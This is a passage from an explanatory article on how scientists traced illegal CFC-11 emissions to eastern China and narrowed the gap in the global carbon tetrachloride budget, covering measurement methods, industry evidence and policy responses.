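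They say "at least" because unusual winds in the stratosphere may have exaggerated the global rise. Eastern China could account for all of the 6.5 Gg in Montzka's low case, and for about 54 per cent of the later, wind-corrected 13 Gg. This problem affects the regional figure much less, because a change in the stratosphere shifts the background over weeks and months, while the inversion relies on spikes above that background that last hours or days.

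Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in CFC-11 emissions from any other country in eastern Asia, or from other parts of the world with suitable measurements. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, an account by members of the team, adds that most stations in North America and Europe recorded the gradual decline in emissions from surrounding regions that scientists had expected.

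### Tests with other air samples

Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, checked the finding using air from a different place and a different method of calculating emissions. Between 2014 and 2018 they collected 135 canisters of air on the coast of Taiwan, sampling in spring, when prevailing winds bring air from mainland China. They analysed the air at the University of East Anglia. CFC-11 concentrations ranged from 226 to 272 ppt and averaged 3 per cent above the background.

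To find the source, the researchers ran NAME backwards for 12 days from each sample and divided the area into 15 regions. They then checked whether samples contained more CFC-11 when their air had spent more time over a region. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.50 for a region they called East China and below 0.3 for every other region. Their East China includes Shandong and the industrial area around Shanghai, while Hebei lies just to the north.

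For the amount, they relied on gases that came from the same areas as CFC-11 and whose emissions other researchers had already estimated. If two gases come from the same places, the wind dilutes them equally, and the ratio of their enhancements matches the ratio of their emissions:

CFC-11 emissions = other gas's emissions × ratio of enhancements × (molecular weight of CFC-11 ÷ molecular weight of other gas)

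The last factor converts a ratio of molecules into a ratio of masses. For example, China emitted an estimated 134 Gg of the refrigerant HCFC-22 in 2016. The published results imply that each extra 100 ppt of HCFC-22 came with about 12.7 ppt of extra CFC-11. A CFC-11 molecule is 1.59 times as heavy as an HCFC-22 molecule, so estimated CFC-11 emissions are 134 × 0.127 × 1.59, or about 27 Gg a year.

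Adcock and colleagues made seven such estimates using four gases. They ranged from 12 Gg a year to the HCFC-22 figure, with an average of 19 ± 5 Gg. Some cover all of China and others only the east, which may be one reason the average is higher than Rigby's 13.4 Gg. The method assumes that the gases come from exactly the same places, which is unlikely, and that ratios measured in spring hold all year.

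The Taiwan test was not fully independent of the measurements at Gosan. Four of its seven estimates used emissions of carbon tetrachloride or chloroform that other teams had calculated from Gosan data, combined for chloroform with data from Hateruma. An error at Gosan could therefore have affected the Taiwan result. However, the three estimates that used industry figures instead also average about 19 Gg, although they are widely scattered.

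The Taiwan samples are better evidence of large emissions than of an increase. Sampling began in 2014, after emissions had started to rise, so Adcock and colleagues took their earlier figure, 12 Gg a year for 2008–2011, from six older studies that used different methods and covered different areas. The difference of 7 ± 5 Gg a year matches the 7.0 Gg from Gosan and Hateruma, but would be weak evidence of an increase on its own.

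Measurements inside China are consistent with these findings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Constraining Emission Estimates of CFC-11 in Eastern China Based on Local Observations*, used ratios of CFC-11 to other gases at sites in Shandong to estimate that eastern China emitted 14.7 ± 4.3 Gg a year in 2014 and 2017–2018. They warn that this may be an upper limit, because Shandong's air contained unusually large amounts of CFC-11 relative to the other gases. An aircraft also collected 27 samples over neighbouring Hebei in spring 2016. *Airborne Observations of CFCs Over Hebei Province, China in Spring 2016* (2021) reports a median concentration of 281 ppt, about 50 ppt above the global average. One season of flights cannot show a trend, but these flights found high concentrations over one of the two provinces that the inversions had identified.

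A fourth approach used air from far away. Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022), in *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, combined NOAA's regular samples with air that research aircraft had collected over the Pacific and Atlantic. The enhancements there seldom exceeded 3 ppt, so the estimates are rougher. They still overlap with the others:

| Study | Where the air came from | Area covered | Period | Emissions (Gg a year) |
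| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigby and colleagues | Gosan and Hateruma | Eastern mainland China | 2014–2017 | 13.4 ± 1.7 |
| Adcock and colleagues | Taiwan | Eastern China or all of China | 2014–2018 | 19 ± 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Shandong | Eastern China | 2014, 2017–2018 | 14.7 ± 4.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Remote stations and aircraft | Temperate eastern Asia | 2016–2018 | 9–22 |

### How precisely the method located the source

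The inversions narrowed the source to a group of provinces but could not identify a city or factory. The grid squares in Arnold's footprints are only about 30 kilometres across, but the data cannot necessarily separate sources that finely. By the time a plume has crossed the Yellow Sea, gas from neighbouring districts has mixed, and small errors in the modelled wind can shift the plume's apparent origin a long way. The total for eastern China is more reliable than the division between Shandong and Hebei because, as in the two-region example, a wrong split can still match the measurements.

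The two stations also receive useful amounts of air from only part of China. The 13.4 Gg figure covers an area with about 35 per cent of the country's population. Gosan is more sensitive to the north-east than to central and south-eastern China, and gas from the far west arrives too diluted to measure well. Tracing the emissions therefore depended partly on luck. Members of Rigby's team wrote in Dialogue Earth that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. The same would have been true of sources in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

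Emissions from such places could account for the part of the global rise that eastern China does not explain. Hu and colleagues attributed 86 per cent of the rise to Asia (range 59 to 115 per cent). Their best estimates show emissions growing in tropical Asia and temperate western Asia as well as in the east, although none of the three increases is statistically significant on its own. Because they set the background to make global emissions match the box-model results, their work is evidence about each region's share of the rise, not its overall size.

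They could say much less about emissions from the southern continents. They reran the calculation with the prior estimate raised or lowered by 20 Gg a year in one region at a time. The results for Asia, Europe and North America stayed about the same, but those for South America, Africa and Australia changed with the prior, which suggests that the measurements barely constrained them. The growing difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres is better evidence that most of the extra CFC-11 came from the north, though it does not rule out a smaller increase in emissions in the south.

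## Whether the CFC-11 was newly made, and what happened after the findings

The measurements at Gosan and Hateruma show where CFC-11 escaped, but they can't show when it was made, because gas from a new factory is chemically identical to gas from a thirty-year-old refrigerator. The production date matters because leaks from old products are legal, while making new CFC-11 for foam after 2010 broke the treaty's limits. The extra emissions almost certainly came from new production, since old products could not plausibly have released so much gas so suddenly, and Chinese foam makers told interviewers that they were using CFC-11. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level.

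### Could old products have released the gas?

Eastern China emitted an estimated 56 ± 7 Gg of CFC-11 from 2014 to 2017. Old foam and equipment in all of China held an estimated 54 Gg. These products could therefore have supplied the emissions only by releasing all their CFC-11 within four years, including products in provinces too far away for the two stations to measure. About 35 per cent of China's population lives in the area that the stations measure well. If old products were distributed in proportion to population, those in this area held about 19 Gg, a third of the estimated emissions.

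Emissions from a bank should decline gradually, but those from eastern China doubled within a few years. Demolition and scrapping can speed up releases, because breaking foam opens its bubbles, but to explain the rise they would have had to double losses in eastern China without significantly increasing them in neighbouring countries.

Old refrigerators and insulated buildings are mostly where people live, so leaks from them should roughly follow the distribution of the population. But the extra emissions were concentrated around Shandong and Hebei. This is weaker evidence than the quantities, because it is uncertain how the emissions were split between provinces.

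The bank estimate is the weak point in the argument. In 2020 Lickley and colleagues combined production records with atmospheric measurements and concluded that the world's banks were larger than earlier assessments had assumed. Chipperfield and colleagues report that the global CFC-11 bank in 2018 was 900 to 2,300 Gg according to an analysis that used both kinds of evidence, and as high as 1,475 Gg according to a purely bottom-up one. If China's bank was also several times larger than 54 Gg, it could in principle have supplied 56 Gg in four years.

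A larger bank does not explain the timing, though. Global emissions rose by about a quarter between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, then fell by about a quarter in 2019. For old products to cause this, they would have had to start leaking about a quarter faster and then slow down again within a year, whatever the size of the bank. Chipperfield and colleagues conclude from both analyses that the pre-2010 bank is unlikely to have caused the high emissions. A larger bank is more useful for explaining emissions before 2013, which were already higher than many bottom-up estimates.

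### Evidence from carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12

Factories make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride (HF). The reaction swaps one chlorine atom for fluorine, and a second swap turns some of the CFC-11 into CFC-12:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F (CFC-11) + HCl

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) + HCl

Making CFC-11 usually releases some of the raw material and some of the by-product. Leaks from old CFC-11 foam would not raise emissions of either gas, so a rise in both would point to new production.

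Eastern China's carbon tetrachloride emissions rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10 ± 2 Gg a year in 2014–2017, then returned to about the earlier level in 2017–2019. The rise is only moderate evidence that CFC-11 was newly made, because it is a little less than two standard deviations from zero and the gas also escapes from other chemical plants.

The record for CFC-12 is harder to reconcile with it. Factories typically make the two gases together, yet CFC-12 emissions never rose as CFC-11 emissions did. Their decline slowed instead, from 12 ± 2 per cent a year globally in 2000–2009 to 5 ± 2 per cent a year in 2010–2017. They then dropped by 38 ± 15 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to 21 ± 7 Gg, at about the same time as CFC-11 emissions fell.

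The missing rise in CFC-12 does not rule out new production, because a factory can adjust the reaction to make mostly CFC-11. Producers may also have captured the CFC-12 and sold it for cooling equipment, which would release it slowly. In eastern China, emissions of both CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride were higher than expected after 2013, and both fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. That order makes sense if factories cut production first, while foam makers used up their stocks and recently made foam kept leaking CFC-11.

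### What foam makers said

Reporters and campaigners talked to Chinese companies before atmospheric scientists had traced the emissions to particular provinces. In June 2018 the New York Times reported from Xingfu, a town in Shandong, where people in the refrigerator business described using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make polyurethane insulation. Several said the practice was common in their industry.

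People selling foam chemicals may exaggerate, and interviews cannot establish how much gas an industry uses. EFCTC, a trade body for European fluorocarbon producers, noted that a press article had linked the emissions to fairly small-scale foam making, and asked for further investigation to establish the full facts. But companies had little reason to admit falsely to breaking the law. The interviews also provided information on who was using the gas and for what, which the air samples could not.

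The parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises them on industrial questions, also judged insulating foam the most likely use of the CFC-11. Foam makers probably used it to save money. In developing countries, they had largely replaced CFC-11 with HCFC-141b, which does less damage to ozone. The Protocol froze production of such substitutes in developing countries in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions began to rise. HCFC-141b became scarcer and more expensive, while CFC-11 was cheap to make and worked well in the same kinds of foam.

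If the gas went into foam, production must have been much larger than the extra emissions, because most of the gas stays in the bubbles at first:

New production ≈ extra emissions ÷ share that escapes soon after manufacture

If a quarter of the gas escapes early, for example, extra emissions of 13 Gg a year require production of 52 Gg a year. The panel estimated production at roughly 40 to 70 Gg a year, which is more than the 31.8 Gg that all countries reported making in 2002, when production was still legal in developing countries. The production estimate is much less certain than the emissions estimate because it depends on the type of foam and on how much gas escapes while workers make and install the foam.

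### How China and the treaty's parties responded

China's environment ministry began a national inspection campaign in the summer of 2018. The ministry reported that inspectors visited more than 1,000 firms and found only a few making or using CFC-11, which together had tens of tons of the gas. The authorities shut down illegal workshops and tightened supervision of plants that produce carbon tetrachloride. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the owner of a foam company to prison for using CFC-11.

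Inspectors found very little CFC-11 compared with the atmospheric estimates. Even 100 tons is only 0.1 Gg, between 1 and 2 per cent of eastern China's extra 7 Gg a year. The small finds don't necessarily contradict the estimates, because inspectors find only what a workshop has in stock on the day they arrive, and a workshop that makes gas to order may have little in stock but produce a lot over a year. News coverage in May and June had also given operators time to move or hide their supplies. Still, nobody could have inferred a problem of this size from the seizures alone, and China's inspections did not provide an independent estimate of how much CFC-11 its factories had made.

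In November 2018 the treaty's parties adopted Decision XXX/3, which asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a report on the emissions. The panel was to give a preliminary version to a working group in 2019, an update to that year's meeting of the parties and a final version in 2020. It delivered the final version in early 2021, after asking for extra time to include new evidence that emissions had fallen. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel completed its own investigation in September 2019.

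Neither report could force anyone to stop. The parties relied on China to investigate firms on its territory, and they could use the atmospheric data to check whether its campaign was working.

### The fall in emissions

*Nature* published two papers on the decline in February 2021. In one, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had fallen by 18 ± 6 Gg, from 70 ± 10 Gg in 2018 to about 52 Gg in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 1.6 ppt between 2018 and 2019, compared with about 1.1 ppt a year in 2014–2018. The simple formula, with a lifetime of 57.5 years, gives emissions of about 54 Gg for 2019. By late 2019 and early 2020 the concentration was falling by 2.3 ppt a year, the fastest decline since measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres also shrank, from 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017 to 2.1 ppt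 in 2019.

Unusual winds could explain part of a one-year change in the global estimate, but regional measurements showed a steep fall too. For the other *Nature* paper, researchers applied four inversion methods to the data from Gosan and Hateruma up to 2019:

| Period | Emissions from eastern China (Gg a year) |
| --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

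The middle figure follows from the reported fall of 10 ± 3 Gg. The numbers differ from the earlier ones of 6.4 and 13.4 Gg, but within the uncertainties. The fall is further evidence that old products were not the source, since nobody had removed enough old foam from eastern China to cut leaks by two-thirds.

Foam made during those years will leak CFC-11 for decades. Eastern China's bank may have been up to 112 Gg larger in 2019 than before 2013. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the new production had added 90 to 725 Gg to the global bank by the start of 2020. The range is wide because nobody knows how much CFC-11 the factories made.

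The damage to the ozone layer will probably be small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unexpected emissions up to 2019 totaled 120 to 440 Gg. They got the lower figure by assuming that emissions would otherwise have continued their slight 2002–2012 decline, and the higher one by comparing the measurements with a bottom-up forecast of leaks from old products. They estimate that these emissions will delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 state by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

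EFCTC was too relaxed when it argued, in its comment on the original discovery, that the effect on ozone recovery would not be significant even if the extra emissions continued. In the models Chipperfield and colleagues used, every 1,000 Gg of CFC-11 delays recovery by about 3 years globally and by 4 to 7 years over Antarctica. Another fifty years at 13 Gg a year would have added 650 Gg, enough to delay recovery by about 2 years globally and roughly 3 to 5 years over Antarctica.

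### What remains unexplained

Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise and 60 ± 30 per cent of the later fall. Subtracting the region's rise of 7 ± 4 Gg a year from the wind-corrected global rise of 13 ± 7 Gg a year leaves about 6 Gg a year that nobody has traced to a region with confidence. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in this remainder is about 8 Gg a year, so it could be zero. The same subtraction for the fall leaves 8 ± 7 Gg a year.

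The two remainders are similar in size, as they would be if the untraced sources started and stopped at about the same time as those in eastern China. Foam factories in parts of China that the stations measure poorly are an obvious possibility, since the EIA's interviews covered ten provinces. Hu and colleagues also found that most of the global rise came from Asia, which fits this explanation. But the uncertainties are so large that the similarity may be a coincidence.

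It is also unclear whether illegal production has stopped altogether. Emissions in 2019 matched those of 2008–2012, but they should have been lower because old foam had less gas left to lose. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the 2019 emissions were between 1 and 50 Gg above what the pre-2010 bank should have released. That bank could therefore account for nearly all of the CFC-11 emitted in 2019 or almost none of it, with the rest coming from other sources such as recently made foam or continuing production. In the 2022 ozone assessment, published by the World Meteorological Organization, the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel likewise considered the bank estimates too uncertain, and the monitoring network too patchy, to establish whether all the unexpected emissions had ended.

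More recent evidence about China is encouraging but indirect. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 2024 measurements from three Chinese stations and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions had continued to fall. Because CFC-11 factories usually make some CFC-12 too, a large revival of CFC-11 production would probably have slowed that decline. It might not have if the factories were making almost pure CFC-11, which is one possible reason CFC-12 did not rise after 2012. The first chapter of the panel's full 2026 assessment, scheduled for 31 December 2026, will update the figures for ozone-depleting substances.

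The parties have been slow to close the gaps in monitoring. When they met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted no decision on the stations. A new source of CFC-11 in much of Africa or South America would therefore still be hard to trace. The Secretariat also reported that the parties did not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. They reduced routine reporting by their expert committee on foams to once every two years.

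### How long each step took

| Date | Event | Years since the start of 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise | 0 |
| 2016 | NOAA scientists present the slower decline at two conferences | 3–4 |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish the rise and link it to eastern Asia | 5.4 |
| June–July 2018 | Journalists and the EIA report CFC-11 use in China; inspections begin | 5.5 |
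| November 2018 | The parties request reports from their expert panels | 5.9 |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China | 6.4 |
| 2019 | Global and eastern Chinese emissions return to their 2008–2012 levels | 6–7 |
| February 2021 | Two papers document the fall | 8.1 |

Detection took the longest. More than five years passed between the first extra emissions and the paper that reported them, although scientists had noticed the slower decline by 2016. Judging by the titles of their conference talks that year, they had not yet ruled out changes in winds or in the rate at which CFC-11 is destroyed as the cause. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the effect of the winds averages out only over several years.

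Researchers took one more year to locate the main source. They could have located it much sooner, since the instruments at Gosan had been recording larger spikes since 2013. The global result gave them a reason to analyse those spikes for signs of new production. Foam makers' accounts appeared earlier, within about two months of the first paper.

CFC-11 emissions began to fall soon after publication, and the scientists and China's inspectors probably deserve much of the credit for the steep drop in 2019. But in eastern China, CFC-12 emissions had fallen suddenly in about 2016 and carbon tetrachloride emissions in about 2017. If those gases came from the same factories as the CFC-11, some producers had already cut back before May 2018, for reasons that remain unknown.

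## The carbon tetrachloride gap and how it narrowed

Carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed far above the level that countries' reports implied, both before and after the 2010 ban, without a jump like the one in CFC-11 emissions. In 2014 the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel estimated from the reports that 1 to 4 Gg a year was escaping, while measurements of the air gave 57 Gg a year (range 40 to 74). The gap of about 54 Gg a year was roughly four times the rise in CFC-11 emissions that scientists discovered a few years later.

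Errors in both estimates explained much of the gap. Scientists had overestimated how quickly the ocean and soil remove the gas, which made the top-down estimate too high. The bottom-up estimate was too low because it left out several industrial sources. By 2016 researchers had cut the gap to about 15 Gg a year, and later work traced perhaps half of the remainder to emissions from China.

In 2014 Liang, Newman and colleagues pointed out in *The Carbon Tetrachloride (CCl4) Budget* that equipment and storage tanks hold no substantial amount of carbon tetrachloride, so there is no large bank to complicate the calculation. With emissions near zero and the lifetime that scientists then accepted, the concentration should have fallen by about 4 per cent a year, but it was falling by about 1 per cent. A wrong lifetime could produce a constant mismatch like this one.

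The reports also matched the measurements poorly from year to year. They implied a surge in emissions between 1996 and 1998 that should have added about 12 ppt to the air, relative to the underlying decline, but the measured change was 1 or 2 ppt. The *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), from the parties' industrial advisers, corrects two obvious errors in one country's feedstock figures for 1996 and 1997, although it does not name the chemical.

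### Where the gas goes

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys almost all CFC-11. Carbon tetrachloride also disappears in two other places. Some dissolves in the sea and breaks down there, by processes that oceanographers do not fully understand, and microbes in soil consume a smaller amount. Scientists give each process a *partial lifetime*, which is the amount of gas in the air divided by the amount that this process alone removes in a year. Because the yearly losses add up, the lifetimes combine as fractions:

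1 ÷ total lifetime = (1 ÷ stratosphere) + (1 ÷ ocean) + (1 ÷ soil)

At the 2015 workshop on the discrepancy, scientists reviewed new research on the ocean and soil. They concluded that each removes only about half as much carbon tetrachloride as the 2014 assessment had assumed:

| Lifetime (years) | 2014 assessment | After the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stratosphere | 44 | 44 |
| Ocean | 94 | 210 |
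| Soil | 195 | 375 |
| **All three together** | **26** | **33** |

With the longer lifetime, 3.0 per cent of the gas disappears each year instead of 3.8 per cent. That sounds like a small correction, but it has a large effect on calculated emissions. Suppose the concentration is 80 ppt and falls by 1.1 ppt a year. One ppt of carbon tetrachloride corresponds to about 26 Gg, slightly more than for CFC-11 because the molecule is heavier. The mass-balance formula used earlier for CFC-11 then gives:

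| Gg a year, except the first row | 26-year lifetime | 33-year lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount in the air (Gg) | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Yearly loss | 80 | 63 |
| Yearly fall in the amount | 29 | 29 |
| **Emissions (loss minus fall)** | **51** | **34** |

With the values for early 2014 (about 83 ppt, declining by 1.25 per cent a year), the same calculation gives 56 and 38 Gg, close to the published figures. The workshop's participants used a more detailed model and replaced the 57 Gg estimate with an average of 40 Gg a year for 2007–2014 (range 25 to 55).

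The new lifetime is still uncertain, with a range of 28 to 41 years, mainly because of the stratospheric part. In the round-number example, that range alone allows emissions from 22 to 46 Gg. The uncertainty matters more than it did for CFC-11 because scientists needed to know the level of carbon tetrachloride emissions, not just the change.

Even so, if the world had emitted nothing, the measured decline would have required an implausibly long lifetime of 75 to 80 years. Natural sources are too small to explain much of the emissions. Air trapped in polar snow since the 1860s contains 3 to 4 ppt, which limits natural emissions to 3 or 4 Gg a year.

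### A second estimate from the difference between hemispheres

Liang and colleagues also estimated emissions by a method that depends much less on the total lifetime. As with CFC-11, continuing emissions keep concentrations higher in the northern hemisphere than in the southern. The size of this difference was a poor guide to the rise in CFC-11 emissions. In simulations of carbon tetrachloride, however, it followed global emissions closely, with a correlation of 0.96 across four runs that assumed different emissions and lifetimes. The relationship was nearly a straight line:

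Difference between hemispheres = *a* + *b* × emissions

Here *a* is the difference that would remain without emissions, because ocean and land are unevenly distributed between north and south. It was about 0.6 ppt in the simulations. The slope *b* depends on where the emissions occur. If all emissions are in the north, each Gg emitted per year adds 0.066 ppt to the difference.

NOAA's stations recorded a difference of about 1.5 ppt. The simulations suggested that the stations' locations make the difference look 1.2 ppt too small, so Liang and colleagues used a corrected value of 2.7 ppt:

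Emissions = (2.7 − 0.6) ÷ 0.066 ≈ 32 Gg a year

This is a minimum, because emissions in the south reduce the difference, so it takes a larger total to produce the same 2.7 ppt. If only 80 per cent of emissions were in the north, the total would be about 50 Gg. The published best estimate for 2000–2012, with 94 per cent in the north, was 39 Gg a year (range 34 to 45).

The correction is nearly as large as the measured difference and comes entirely from a model. Leaving it out would lower the estimate to 14 Gg, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model simulates the mixing of air. The estimate is still useful as a check because an error in the total lifetime would barely affect it.

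Liang and colleagues then looked for a lifetime that would match both the difference between hemispheres and the slow decline. It had to be 25 to 36 years, in most cases longer than the accepted value. To see whether the stratosphere could be responsible, they simulated much slower destruction there. This required sunlight to break up the gas about 60 per cent more slowly, but the uncertainty in laboratory measurements was only 15 to 20 per cent. The simulated stratosphere also contained more carbon tetrachloride than balloon measurements showed. These results suggested that the ocean and soil were responsible instead, and scientists revised both sinks at the workshop the following year.

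The workshop's participants repeated the hemispheric calculation, using the new loss rates and placing almost all emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. They got 30 ± 5 Gg a year for 2010–2014. They combined this with the first method's 40 Gg and settled on 35 ± 16 Gg.

### Sources that the reports left out

With feedstock leak rates of 0.5 to 2 per cent, the Article 7 reports implied emissions of about 3 Gg a year (range 0 to 8) in 2007–2013. Industry specialists at the workshop instead went through the factories that make or use carbon tetrachloride, process by process.

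Most of it comes from plants that make chloromethanes, a family of chemicals that includes the solvent dichloromethane (CH₂Cl₂) and chloroform (CHCl₃). These plants add chlorine atoms to methyl chloride one at a time:

CH₃Cl + Cl₂ → CH₂Cl₂ + HCl

CH₂Cl₂ + Cl₂ → CHCl₃ + HCl

CHCl₃ + Cl₂ → CCl₄ + HCl

Some molecules always go through the last step, so chloromethane plants make carbon tetrachloride whether or not anyone wants it. It makes up about 4 per cent of output at modern plants and 6 to 8 per cent at older ones. In 2014 the world's 35 chloromethane plants, 16 of them in China, produced about 164 Gg of carbon tetrachloride. Plants that make the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene produced another 39 Gg.

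The specialists estimated these emissions for 2014:

| Source | Emissions (Gg) | Counted in the report-based estimate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use as a raw material, and minor uses | 2 | Yes |
| Production and supply from chloromethane plants | 13 | No |
| Chlorine production and use, old landfills and contaminated soil | up to 10 | No |
| **Total** | **15–25** | |

More than half of the 2 Gg in the first row came from making one insecticide ingredient, mainly in India, where trucks carried carbon tetrachloride from four producers to ten factories.

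The 13 Gg from chloromethane plants is the most important figure and one of the less certain. It is only about 0.5 per cent of the plants' total output, but about 8 per cent of their carbon tetrachloride. The specialists based it on years of conversations with producers, and assumed losses of about 0.4 per cent of output in Europe and 0.9 per cent in India. They knew little about what happened to the tarry waste, which contains some carbon tetrachloride. Some of this waste may have gone illegally into products for thinning bitumen or preserving railway sleepers.

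The estimate in the third row is even rougher. People once used carbon tetrachloride to clean clothes, degrease metal, put out fires and fumigate grain, and they often disposed of it carelessly. Old dumps still release some. The estimate scales up measurements from Australia, which emitted about 0.1 Gg a year, assuming that Australia accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of the world's emissions. Chlorine plants may also emit carbon tetrachloride, because it can form wherever chlorine meets organic material, but nobody had measured these emissions directly.

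Together, the corrections changed the comparison considerably:

| Gg a year | 2014 assessment | After the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-down estimate | 57 | 35 ± 16 |
| Bottom-up estimate | about 3 | 20 ± 5 |
| **Gap** | **54** | **15 (0–32)** |

The gap shrank by 39 Gg, with 22 Gg from lower top-down estimates and 17 Gg from newly counted sources. The two estimates now agreed at the edges of their uncertainties, although the best estimates still differed by 15 Gg.

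### Where the remaining emissions came from

The workshop's participants also compared the industry-based figures with regional measurements of the air:

| Region | Industry-based estimate, 2014 (Gg) | Estimate from the air (Gg a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 ± 0.8 (western Europe, 2006–2014) |
| North America | 1.6 | 4 (2–6.5) (United States, 2008–2012) |
| East Asia | 8.1 | 15 (10–22) (before the 2010 ban) |

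Europe's figures match well. The US figure comes from a 2016 study by Hu and colleagues, who used air samples that NOAA had collected from towers and aircraft across the country. They found emissions more than twice the industry-based estimate, nearly two decades after the United States had ended production for uses that release the gas.

The US emissions were concentrated in areas with chlorine plants, whereas emissions from household bleach and other everyday products would be highest where most people live. Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the gas came from the chlorine plants or from other chemical works, such as chloromethane plants. Their study is good evidence that the missing emissions were mainly industrial. It also shows that the gap existed in a rich country with long-established environmental reporting, not just in China.

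But the largest mismatch was in East Asia. In *Continued Emissions of the Ozone‐Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* (2018), Lunt and colleagues estimated that the region emitted 16 Gg a year (range 9 to 24) between 2009 and 2016, mostly from eastern China. One or more new sources appeared in Shandong after 2012, in the same province and at about the same time as the new CFC-11 emissions.

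In 2021 and 2022 another team took about 12,000 air samples at two sites in Zhejiang province, which are better placed than Gosan to measure emissions from central and south-eastern China. They estimated that eight eastern provinces and municipalities emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 Gg a year, including about 2 Gg from Jiangxi and Fujian, which earlier work based on Gosan had not quantified.

China had reported using 0.12 Gg in 2021 for purposes that release the gas. The large gap doesn't prove that the report was false, because leaks from feedstock and by-products do not count as consumption. The team also sampled factory exhaust in 17 industries and found the highest average concentration in machinery manufacturing, about 70 times the level in clean air. This suggests where inspectors might look, but it doesn't show how much those factories emit, which also depends on how much exhaust they release.

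*Persistent emissions of ozone-depleting carbon tetrachloride from China during 2011–2021* (2025), by An and colleagues, estimates emissions for the whole country. They applied inverse modelling to measurements from a network of Chinese sites and found that China emitted roughly 16 to 25 Gg a year, about half of the global total. Previous inventories of China's known sources came to less than 6 Gg a year. They attributed part of the difference to feedstock leaks, by-products and the illegal production of CFC-11, but could not explain another 4 to 15 Gg a year.

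These results trace part of the global gap to China. For 2019, scientists' best estimates of global emissions were 43 Gg based on air measurements and 26 Gg based on known sources, a gap of 17 Gg. China's unexplained emissions could account for between a quarter and almost all of that. According to MIT's *Tracing persistent ozone-depleting emissions to their source*, China produced about half of the unexplained emissions. Ronald Prinn, a scientist on the study, said that identifying the main sources outside China would require measurements in places such as South Asia and South America.

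The Chinese data also cast doubt on the workshop's leading explanation. If chloromethane plants lost a constant share of their output, emissions should have grown along with the industry. Peking University's *Key Breakthroughs in CCl₄ Emission Source Apportionment Research Support Ozone Protection Efforts* reports that emissions fell slightly. Other researchers, using leak rates measured at Chinese plants, put the plants' emissions at 2.2 ± 1.6 Gg in 2019, compared with the 6.5 Gg that the industry specialists had assumed for 2014. The plants may have become cleaner because China tightened its supervision of them after the CFC-11 discovery, or the estimate for 2014 may have been too high.

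China's unexplained emissions had fallen to a fairly low level by 2021, while leaks from feedstock use kept growing. In April 2025 the Chinese government issued a plan to tighten its quotas for feedstock carbon tetrachloride and to monitor by-product emissions more closely.

### Leaks from permitted feedstock

In 1994, the parties' advisers estimated that about 0.5 per cent of feedstock escapes from well-run factories. The real figure appears to be several times higher. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026), Reimann and colleagues use 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride and 3.6 per cent for most other feedstocks. The 3.6 per cent comprises 2.5 per cent lost in production, 0.5 per cent in distribution and 0.6 per cent when factories turn the feedstock into other chemicals.

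TEAP puts the feedstock use of carbon tetrachloride in 2024 at 343,035 tons. A loss rate of 0.5 per cent would mean emissions of 1.7 Gg, and a rate of 4.3 per cent would mean nearly 15 Gg. TEAP nevertheless writes that only a "relatively minor to insignificant quantity" of feedstock will escape, depending on how well factories control their emissions. A 4.3 per cent loss may be minor as a share of production, but the quantity is about twice the rise in eastern China's CFC-11 emissions.

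Analysts adopted the higher rate partly to close the gap with the atmospheric measurements, so the bottom-up estimate is no longer an independent check on those measurements. A leak rate set too high could also hide undeclared production. The 3.6 per cent figure for other feedstocks has better support. Scientists first derived a range of 2 to 4 per cent by dividing emissions measured in the air by reported production, and TEAP's industry data later produced a similar figure.

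Reimann and colleagues calculated that if feedstocks keep leaking at current rates, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073. If factories had cut leaks to 0.5 per cent from 2024, they would return to that level in 2066. The difference is 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, and carbon tetrachloride contributes more to it than any other feedstock. The treaty permits these leaks, but they could do several times as much damage as the illegal production of CFC-11, whose unexpected emissions up to 2019 will delay global recovery by an estimated 0.4 to 1.3 years.

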